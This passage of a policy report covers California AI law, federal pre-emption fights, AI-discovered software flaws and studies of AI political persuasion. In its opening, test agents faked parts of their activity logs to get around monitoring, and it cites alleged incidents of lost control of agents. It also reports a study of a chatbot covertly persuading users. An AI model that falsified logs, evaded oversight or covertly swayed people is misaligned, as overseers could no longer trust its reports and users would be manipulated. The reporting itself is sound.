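For most kinds of incident, SB 53 requires a report only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, or if a catastrophic risk has caused harm. It also requires a report, even without harm, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. The agents had faked parts of their activity logs in a test meant to measure hacking, not deception, so the incident was arguably reportable. That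 depends on what "materially increased" means, which the statute does not explain.

Wiener, who was running for Congress at the time, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Nobody can verify this because the bill never took effect, but its audits would at least have given outsiders a regular look at OpenAI's safety practices. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent safety assessments, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

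California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then used much older law to sue OpenAI on November 16 for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

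Public nuisance law protects rights that a community shares and does not require 50 victims, so it comes closer than SB 53 to the idea of societal harm. No court has yet decided whether it applies to an AI company's tests. The unfair competition penalties are only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so a court order to change how OpenAI works would probably matter more.

California legislators proposed much stricter rules on December 7. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one of the bills, SB 27, would limit the computing power companies use for AI research and require a delay before a new model can help develop the next one. Mowshowitz supports the bill, but would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively.

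### Attempts to override state law

Congress can pre-empt state laws by passing a federal law that overrides them. In 2025 the Senate removed a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters then tried to add pre-emption to the annual defense bill, and 36 state attorneys general opposed the attempt, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.

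President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC has opposed each federal attempt since then and argues that no president or agency can erase a state law. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge one in court, which may make a state hesitate.

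The most detailed attempt to pre-empt state AI laws is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). In return, the federal government would require audits of leading developers every six months (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The audits would go beyond anything in SB 53. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly regulate AI development, so California and New York would probably lose their laws on catastrophic risk for those three years.

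Industry's main argument for a single federal standard is that small companies cannot follow many different state laws. Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned of "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" after Newsom signed SB 53 (Fortune, 2025). This argument is stronger against laws like Colorado's original one, which covered any company that used a high-risk system, than against SB 53. SB 53 applies to few companies, and New York largely copied it.

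House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Smith and colleagues still consider a federal standard possible but do not expect the elections to end the differences between states.

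### Proposals to limit superintelligence and the pace of progress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in September 2026 to prevent people from building AI they cannot control. The bill defines the danger by what a system can do. According to the sponsors' summary, it would ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks" and systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set rules. Individuals who violated it could face up to 20 years in prison.

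*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several AI company employees support the bill, but that it faced long odds in the Republican Congress. It will expire when that Congress ends in January unless its sponsors introduce it again. The bill's definition is also a problem, because today's models already outperform most people at many tasks. A company would need to know which tasks count, and how many, to tell whether it was committing a crime.

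Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a less drastic law in November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He worries that AI could improve faster than safety work, especially when models help build their successors. His outline includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

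OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested on November 30 that AI labs agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and that labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate.

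| Proposal | Risk it targets | Legal status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Conflicting state rules and dangers from leading models | Draft, not formally introduced |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Loss of human control, including human extinction | Introduced in Congress, not passed |
| Amodei's outline | AI progress that outruns safety work | Essay with no legal force |
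| OpenAI's capability limits | AI that exceeds human ability without adequate safeguards | Proposed agreement between labs with no legal force |

### Arguments for and against a countable definition

The best reason to define catastrophe by deaths and dollars is that a company should be able to know what the law requires before the state fines it. Colorado's broader law drew a lawsuit over vagueness and never took effect, whereas SB 53 has applied since January. Counting deaths and dollars also avoids having to measure damage to democracy, for which there is no accepted test, a problem that the EU's Code of Practice faces. A duty to prevent harmful political persuasion would also raise difficulties under American free speech law, because officials would have to decide which arguments are harmful. Other laws and regulators already cover elections, financial markets and monopolies, although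 they were not designed with AI in mind.

Another argument for starting narrowly is that lawmakers can learn from the results. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, and so to ease the dilemma about timing that the UN panel also raised. The reporting threshold works against this purpose. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report an attack by 700 agents that injured nobody, although a state could learn from such an event. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses so that they can learn without waiting for a crash.

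The single-incident condition also excludes harm spread across unrelated incidents. Ten incidents that each kill 40 people would all fall below the threshold despite causing 400 deaths, while one that kills 51 people would meet it. The condition is reasonable for identifying sudden disasters but poor for identifying widespread ones. Lowering the threshold would help with repeated accidents, but no threshold of deaths or dollars would cover harm to an election or a company with too much political power, because those are different kinds of damage.

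Legislators could keep the narrow definition for fines and use a broader one for reports, since a mistaken report does much less harm than a mistaken fine. SB 53 already does this in a small way. If someone steals a model and the theft causes only property damage, the developer does not have to report it unless the damage amounts to a catastrophe, but the law's whistleblower chapter counts any such theft as a critical safety incident.

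## AI discovery of software flaws in 2026 and the offense-defense balance

The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. It became a practical question in 2026, when AI models found very large numbers of software flaws. Attackers used only a small share of these flaws, but people fixed the flaws much more slowly than AI found them.

### From territory to software

The idea of an offense-defense balance comes from the study of war. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, described how a state that arms only to protect itself can make its neighbors less safe, and they may arm in turn. Jervis argued that cooperation is easier when defending is easier than attacking, and when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A program that searches for software flaws is more ambiguous than a border fortress, because its owner can use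 the results to repair a system or to break into one.

Critics objected that the offense-defense balance had no agreed definition and that nobody could measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann replied in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* by defining it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A higher ratio is better for the defender. For example, if the defender has spent $10 billion and the attacker would need to spend $30 billion, the ratio is 3.

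Software differs from territory in ways that help both attackers and defenders. An army that captures a bridge gains only that bridge, but a flaw in a popular program exists in every copy, so an attacker who finds it may be able to use it against thousands of organizations. A patch, which is a repair to the program, is also easy to copy, but it has to reach every machine, and some old machines cannot run it. The defender's main advantage is that a developer can search a program for flaws before releasing it.

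*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In its simple models of ground invasions and of attacks through undiscovered software flaws, more investment favors attackers at first and defenders once investment is high enough.

As attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws, the number of flaws that attackers can use can rise before it falls. Suppose, for illustration, that a program has ten serious flaws and that each side independently has the same chance, *p*, of finding any one of them. Attackers can use a flaw that they find and defenders miss, so the expected number of usable flaws is 10 × *p* × (1 − *p*). If *p* is 10 percent, the result is 0.9. At 50 percent it rises to 2.5, because attackers find more flaws and defenders still miss half. At 99 percent it falls to about 0.1,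 because defenders miss almost none.

The calculation so far assumes that every machine gets every patch. If a machine gets a given patch only with probability *r*, the expected number of usable flaws on it is 10 × *p* × (1 − *r* × *p*).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Every machine gets the patch | 90% of machines get it | Half of machines get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
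| 50% | 2.50 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.71 | 4.95 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 1.08 | 5.00 |

If patches reach only half of the machines, the phase that favors defenders never begins, however good both sides become at searching for flaws. Even if patches reach 90 percent, the last figure is slightly worse than the first.

The model is crude because it treats the two searches as independent. Attackers and defenders with similar AI models would probably find many of the same flaws, which helps a defender who searches first. The model also leaves out that a published patch can show attackers where the flaw was, which endangers anyone who has not installed it.

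### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a general-purpose model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It gave access to a small group of partners through a program called Project Glasswing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Amazon Web Services was one of them. Anthropic thought the model was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare, according to Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic also published a 244-page description of the model, its first for a model that customers could not buy.

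A restricted release is meant to improve defenders' search for flaws without improving attackers' search. Suppose defenders now find 90 percent of the ten flaws in the example and attackers still find 10 percent. If every machine gets the patches, the expected number of flaws attackers can use is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1. If attackers had the same model and also found 90 percent, it would be 0.9. The benefit lasts only until attackers get a comparable model, and in the meantime one company decides who is protected first.

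InfoQ (2026) describes a Reddit discussion in which commenters asked whether Anthropic's announcement was marketing and recalled GPT-2, an early model that OpenAI initially withheld over safety concerns. Their suspicion was reasonable in April, when most of the evidence came from Anthropic.

Independent evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, often test AI models' cyber abilities on simulated networks. These tests allow a fair comparison between models, but a simulated network may have no staff who notice an intruder and respond, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-defended company. The break-in at Hugging Face in July was stronger evidence because the target was a real company.

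OpenAI adopted a milder form of staged access in September, after concluding that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. It planned to release the model broadly but limit the most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This approach gives the public a useful model sooner, but it depends on safeguards that stop ordinary users from reaching the restricted capabilities. Glasswing's partners also seem to have had a fairly short head start, since OpenAI had a model that worried it within five months.

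### Flaws found, exploited and repaired

By November 13, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws recorded in 2026 in the public catalog that numbers known software flaws (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). The website CVE.ICU counted 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Anthropic is credited with only 442 of the entries, so most of the searching took place elsewhere.

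A higher count can be good news, because the flaws were already in the software and someone has to find them before anyone can repair them. VulnCheck also found that attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, a share that has stayed stable. But the total has doubled, so the same share means twice as many exploited flaws. Based on CVE.ICU's totals, 1.4 percent is about 670 flaws in 2025 and about 1,370 in the first ten and a half months of 2026.

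Other researchers found slower growth in exploitation. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports an analysis by Talos, Cisco's threat research unit. Talos used the list of exploited flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains. Google's researchers counted flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

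| Researchers | Flaws recorded | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | More than doubled | About 1.4% in both years, so the number also more than doubled |
| Cisco Talos | Up 105% in a year | Up 37% |
| Google | 5,045 in January, 10,740 in August | 141 in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025 |

Google's figures average 17.6 exploited flaws a month in 2026, up about two thirds from 10.6 a month in 2025. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's increase as almost 100 percent, possibly because it compares different periods. VulnCheck's percentage implies about ten times as many exploited flaws as Google counted. All three sets of figures show more exploitation. If Talos is right, however, the share of flaws exploited fell by about a third, and defenders are doing better than VulnCheck's stable percentage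 suggests.

Microsoft's monthly patches show how much work the new flaws create. By Talos's count, Microsoft averaged about 100 security advisories a month before June. It issued 975 in September and 1,415 in October, including 85 critical ones in October. Attackers had already exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws.

Those small numbers exclude attacks made after a patch is released. Google's researchers attributed the rise in exploitation mainly to the rapid use of already public flaws, and found that hackers were getting better at using AI to study patches. A large release of patches therefore protects the organizations that install them quickly, but can put the others in more danger than before.

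Maintainers, the people who look after a program and who are often volunteers, also have to patch the flaws that AI finds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only about 4 percent were marked as fixed. If maintainers made those repairs at an even pace over the seven months after April, they fixed 31 a month and would need another 13 years to fix the rest. The true pace is probably faster, because the ledger may lag behind the repairs and maintainers can use AI too.

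A repair queue grows when reports of software flaws arrive faster than people can deal with them. Suppose a team receives 100 reports a month and fixes 80, so its queue grows by 20 a month. If AI then doubles the reports to 200 and helps the team fix 120, the queue grows by 80 a month, four times as fast, even though the team fixes 50 percent more flaws.

The length of the queue matters less if the team repairs the right flaws first. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends that security teams consider evidence of exploitation, how exposed the affected machines are and how important they are to the business, instead of relying on severity scores alone. If attackers exploit 1.4 percent of flaws, a queue of 960 contains about 13 they will use. Nobody can identify all 13 in advance, but a team that guesses well can remove much of the danger without clearing the queue.

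### What AI added to the Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). A November report in Futurism on Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

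In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element in the hack and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, AI seems to have helped the hackers mainly by giving them another target, and denying them AI of their own would have changed little. Removing Binance's tool would have closed one route, though patient thieves might have found another.

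Despite its size, the theft is therefore weak evidence that AI makes attackers more skilled. It is also weak evidence against that claim, because a state-backed group already has experts and time, and so has less to gain from an AI assistant than a criminal with neither. The case does show that a company that adopts AI to work faster also has to defend the AI, which comparisons of attackers' and defenders' tools usually leave out.

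Because people directed the attack, the theft would probably not have counted as a catastrophe under California's SB 53, although the loss was more than six times the law's $1 billion threshold.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Some flaws are in the mathematics that many programs share. Cryptography keeps data secret and shows who sent it, usually by relying on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve. If someone finds an easier way to solve one of these problems, programs that rely on it may become insecure even if their code has no mistakes.

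In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature method, and on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used encryption method. Neither result affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought the timing was good because the world is moving to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist future quantum computers, and AI can test the new methods before everyone depends on them. Defenders have the same advantage when they search software for flaws before releasing it.

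Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government and were withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

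Officials had already announced part of this. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects American secrets, urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". A day later, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*), but he did not name the algorithms.

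The switch will be slow even for governments. An executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). The new methods may also need replacing one day. Separate research by Anthropic weakened the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Anthropic found no practical way to break the standards but became "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, assessed the research and remained confident in the standards. Organizations would be wise to build systems that let them replace one method with another.

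Secrecy has drawbacks as well. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argued that people were panicking because they lacked solid information. Soghoian wanted cryptographers to be briefed and free to talk, and NIST to speak for the government instead of the NSA. An agency whose job is to break codes has a reason to keep some weaknesses secret, even when it also wants its own country's systems to be safe. The difficulty Jervis described in telling offense from defense exists here within one agency.

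The NSA may go further and restrict AI research on code-breaking. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on anonymous sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused such research at the agency's request. The NSA is considering requiring security clearances for sensitive work, seeing important findings first, and limiting what commercial users can do. Altman thinks such decisions belong to the government. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", so foreign companies would do the research instead.

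One of the sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A 60-day pause would use up two thirds of such a lead, although the lead in cryptography may differ from the lead in general ability. Withholding details while people replace weak systems is easier to justify than stopping the search, because a pause stops American defenders from searching while foreign attackers can continue.

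### Who gains in the long run

There is a good case that defenders will eventually gain more from AI than attackers. Talos expects the surge in reported flaws to level off once AI has searched the limited stock of old code. Developers can then use AI to search each new program before release. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a VulnCheck researcher said in July that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. In August, more than 100 companies said in an open letter that AI already gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

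The supply of old flaws may last longer than Talos expects, because a more capable model may find flaws that earlier models missed. Each new model could then start another surge of discoveries in programs that people thought they had already checked. AI also now writes a great deal of new code, which has flaws of its own.

The companies behind the August letter also warned of a "limited window" to strengthen defenses, and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many of these companies have a commercial interest in the subject because they sell AI or security products, but governments gave similar warnings. In June, agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said the timeline was months, not years, as NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced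 Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports. NCSC's *Cyber chief* expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years, and blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place.

A long-run advantage may not help everyone. A hypothetical hospital, for example, owns a scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business, so nobody will write a patch. For that machine, *r* is zero and the expected number of usable flaws is 10 × *p*. As *p* rises from 10 to 99 percent, that number rises from 1 to 9.9, and defenders can't lower it by searching for flaws. The hospital can disconnect the scanner from its network or buy another, but either option would be expensive or inconvenient.

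Both predictions can therefore be right about different organizations. A large cloud company with automatic updates may soon be safer than it was before AI, while a small water utility becomes easier to attack. Average security across organizations would hide both this difference and the danger that an attack on the utility poses to others, since even well-protected businesses need water. Banks also depend on shared services, so cyberattacks are a concern for them too.

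### Staged access, disclosure and duties to repair

The most visible policies of 2026, the restricted releases and the pause in cryptography research, came from agreements between companies or from requests by the NSA. Legislators could make staged access a legal requirement. They could also require that hospitals, utilities and volunteer maintainers get early help from a powerful model, because developers may otherwise favor their large customers. The period of restricted access should be long enough for patches to reach users. A list of trusted testers that grows too long will eventually include someone who leaks or misuses the access.

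Disclosure rules were easier to design when reports came in slowly. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maintainer privately and publishes the details later, often after a fixed period such as 90 days. If thousands of reports arrive at once, the details may become public before an overworked volunteer has had time to repair the flaws. But without a deadline, companies can ignore reports indefinitely. One compromise would give maintainers more time if the finder sends no tested patch, which would also discourage people from sending many unchecked AI reports.

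Some duties to repair flaws already exist. In 2021, CISA ordered US civilian agencies to meet deadlines for fixing flaws that it lists as exploited. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, manufacturers were to report exploited flaws within 24 hours starting in September 2026, and to provide security updates during a product's support period starting in December 2027. These duties suit products whose makers still exist and support them, but they do nothing for the scanner in the example. Fining the hospital would only leave it with less money to replace the machine. Public money for replacements and for volunteer maintainers would probably achieve more in such cases.

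Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice already have to assess cyber offense, and regulators could add a defensive duty. Before releasing a model that had found thousands of serious flaws, a company would have to show what share had been repaired and help with the rest. Anthropic's ledger suggests that companies could publish this figure, though a regulator would have to check it. Requiring every flaw to be repaired would go too far, because a single unresponsive maintainer could block a release, and attackers might get a similar model from another country in the meantime. A lower target that prioritized software used by hospitals and utilities would avoid most of that problem.

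## AI persuasion and elections

AI could weaken democracy in three ways. Chatbots could persuade people to change their votes. Cheap synthetic content could make it harder for the public to find out what is true. AI could also overload the institutions that take public input, such as agencies and election offices, or take over part of their work. Researchers have tested persuasion most thoroughly. They have found that AI can change political opinions in a few minutes of conversation, but that people rarely have such conversations unless someone pays them to.

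### Persuasion in a paid conversation

In the largest experiment, British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, *Science*, December 2025). Its three studies had 76,977 responses in total. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with the model for about nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The researchers told the model which side to argue and gave it one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or supplying facts. They measured the effect against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

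The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it wrote. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. The researchers also measured how much more persuasive different changes made a model.

| Change | Added effect in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
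| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Instruction to supply facts instead of simply to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.4 |

Tailoring messages with personal data made AI only slightly more persuasive, though many people fear this use. Picking the best of several replies made a small open model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Anyone can download such a model, so safeguards at the largest companies would not stop a determined group from using one.

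The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and these were often wrong. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 percent as accurate. Telling the newer version of GPT-4o to supply facts lowered its accuracy from 78 to 62 percent. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, but that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because one model that was told to make up information made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. A rule requiring accuracy would therefore protect the public's knowledge of the facts, but might not make AI much less persuasive.

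Lin and colleagues tested persuasion about real candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* the same month. Vargiu and Nai (2025) explain in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support moved by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. Polskie Radio, the Polish public broadcaster, cites a co-author as saying that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris and likely Harris voters moved 2.3 points toward Trump, though other reports put the shift toward Trump at 1.5 points. These effects are roughly four times as large as those of video ads in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

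Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland, and one in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. In Massachusetts the effect exceeded 10 points, perhaps because fewer people had firm views. Models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told all of them to stick to facts.

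David Rand, a senior author of both papers, told Scientific American that the results go against the usual view that political opinions are extremely hard to change. Experiments disagree, however, about whether conversation is more persuasive than a static message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Both teams found little benefit from tailoring, so that result is fairly secure.

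A shift of 3.9 points on a scale of support does not mean that 3.9 percent of people changed their vote. Someone whose support for Harris rose from 10 to 14 would still vote for Trump. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025) and had agreed to listen.

### Debaters, canvassers and petitions

A year later, AI was also more persuasive than experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who could choose the issues and research them in advance, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best performers. AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers.

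AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. AI limited to human speed and length did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Debaters might do better against AI in a live spoken argument than these results suggest, because speech limits how many claims anyone can make.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A conversation in the last week of a campaign would therefore matter much more than one several months earlier.

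Campaigns also need people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among existing supporters of the cause. A campaign could therefore use AI to gain votes by getting its supporters to the polls. But voting takes more effort than signing a petition, so the effect on turnout could be much smaller.

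### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

People usually ask chatbots about things other than politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied persuasion during ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

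Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which measure how widely opinions vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If basic income had been on a ballot, the covert method would have moved about 1 percent of votes and the open conversation 21 percent. The 1 percent result could easily be due to chance, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percent.

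The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of users never saw the subject come up, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to encourage it. Even users who did receive an argument changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a full discussion. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, which would be a commercial problem for a company that tried covert persuasion.

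A company might be able to persuade people more effectively than the chatbot in this experiment did, because Velez and colleagues instructed the chatbot through a prompt, did not train it to persuade, and deliberately kept it restrained. But they also made persuasion easier than usual by choosing a subject on which few people have firm views and paying participants to use the chatbot every week. They expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

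### Effect, reach and the winning margin

Persuasion has to reach enough people to change an election result. The number of switched votes is the number of people reached multiplied by the effect on each, and every switch changes the margin by two votes. In the invented election described earlier, ten million people voted, and four million of candidate A's supporters used an assistant that leaned toward B. If 100,000 of those supporters had a full persuasive conversation with an effect of 21 percentage points, 21,000 would switch and the margin would change by 42,000 votes.

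The effect would be smaller if the conversation took place months before the vote. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest with the debaters, the effect on opinion faded from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the effect here faded in the same proportion, 21 points would become about 3. The table shows what share of the four million users the assistant would have to persuade in full conversations for B to win.

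| A's lead without AI | Voters who must switch | Users needed just before the vote (21 points) | Users needed months earlier (3 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 votes (0.2 percentage points) | 10,001 | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| 100,000 votes (1 point) | 50,001 | 6.0% | 42% |
| 500,000 votes (5 points) | 250,001 | 30% | More than all of them |

Covert persuasion has a smaller effect but doesn't require anyone's cooperation. An effect of 1 percentage point on all four million users would switch 40,000 votes, enough to reverse the smallest lead in the table but not the other two. Even weak persuasion could therefore change the result of a very close election, but a five-point lead is fairly safe unless millions of people have long political conversations with the same assistant. If other assistants lean toward A, some of the effect will cancel out.

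Conversations with AI about elections are still rare. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which 0.51 percent of American conversations with its model Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent included a request for a voting recommendation. The share of people who have such conversations could be much larger. In the basic income experiment, 3.4 percent of conversations reached 60 percent of users over eight weeks.

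People also seem to look for more political information as an election approaches, and they want information more than recommendations, according to Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*. But requests for information can lead to recommendations. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a liberal voter who asked Claude for strategic advice on stopping the Republican Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over City Council member Nithya Raman. Bass and Raman advanced, and Pratt lost. The advice answered the voter's question and may have been sensible, but if thousands of people asked the same thing, one company's model could influence which candidate advanced from a primary.

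### The case against alarm

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the best-known skeptical argument in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), before most of these experiments. They argued that generative AI increases the supply of false content, which was already plentiful, while demand limits how much of it people consume. Most people see little misinformation, and those who see a lot usually look for it because it supports what they already believe. People also have only a few hours to spend reading, so producing more false posts does not increase the number of posts they read.

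Simon writes in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that a world in which AI persuasion decides elections "isn’t even close". He worries more that AI will slowly erode trust in institutions.

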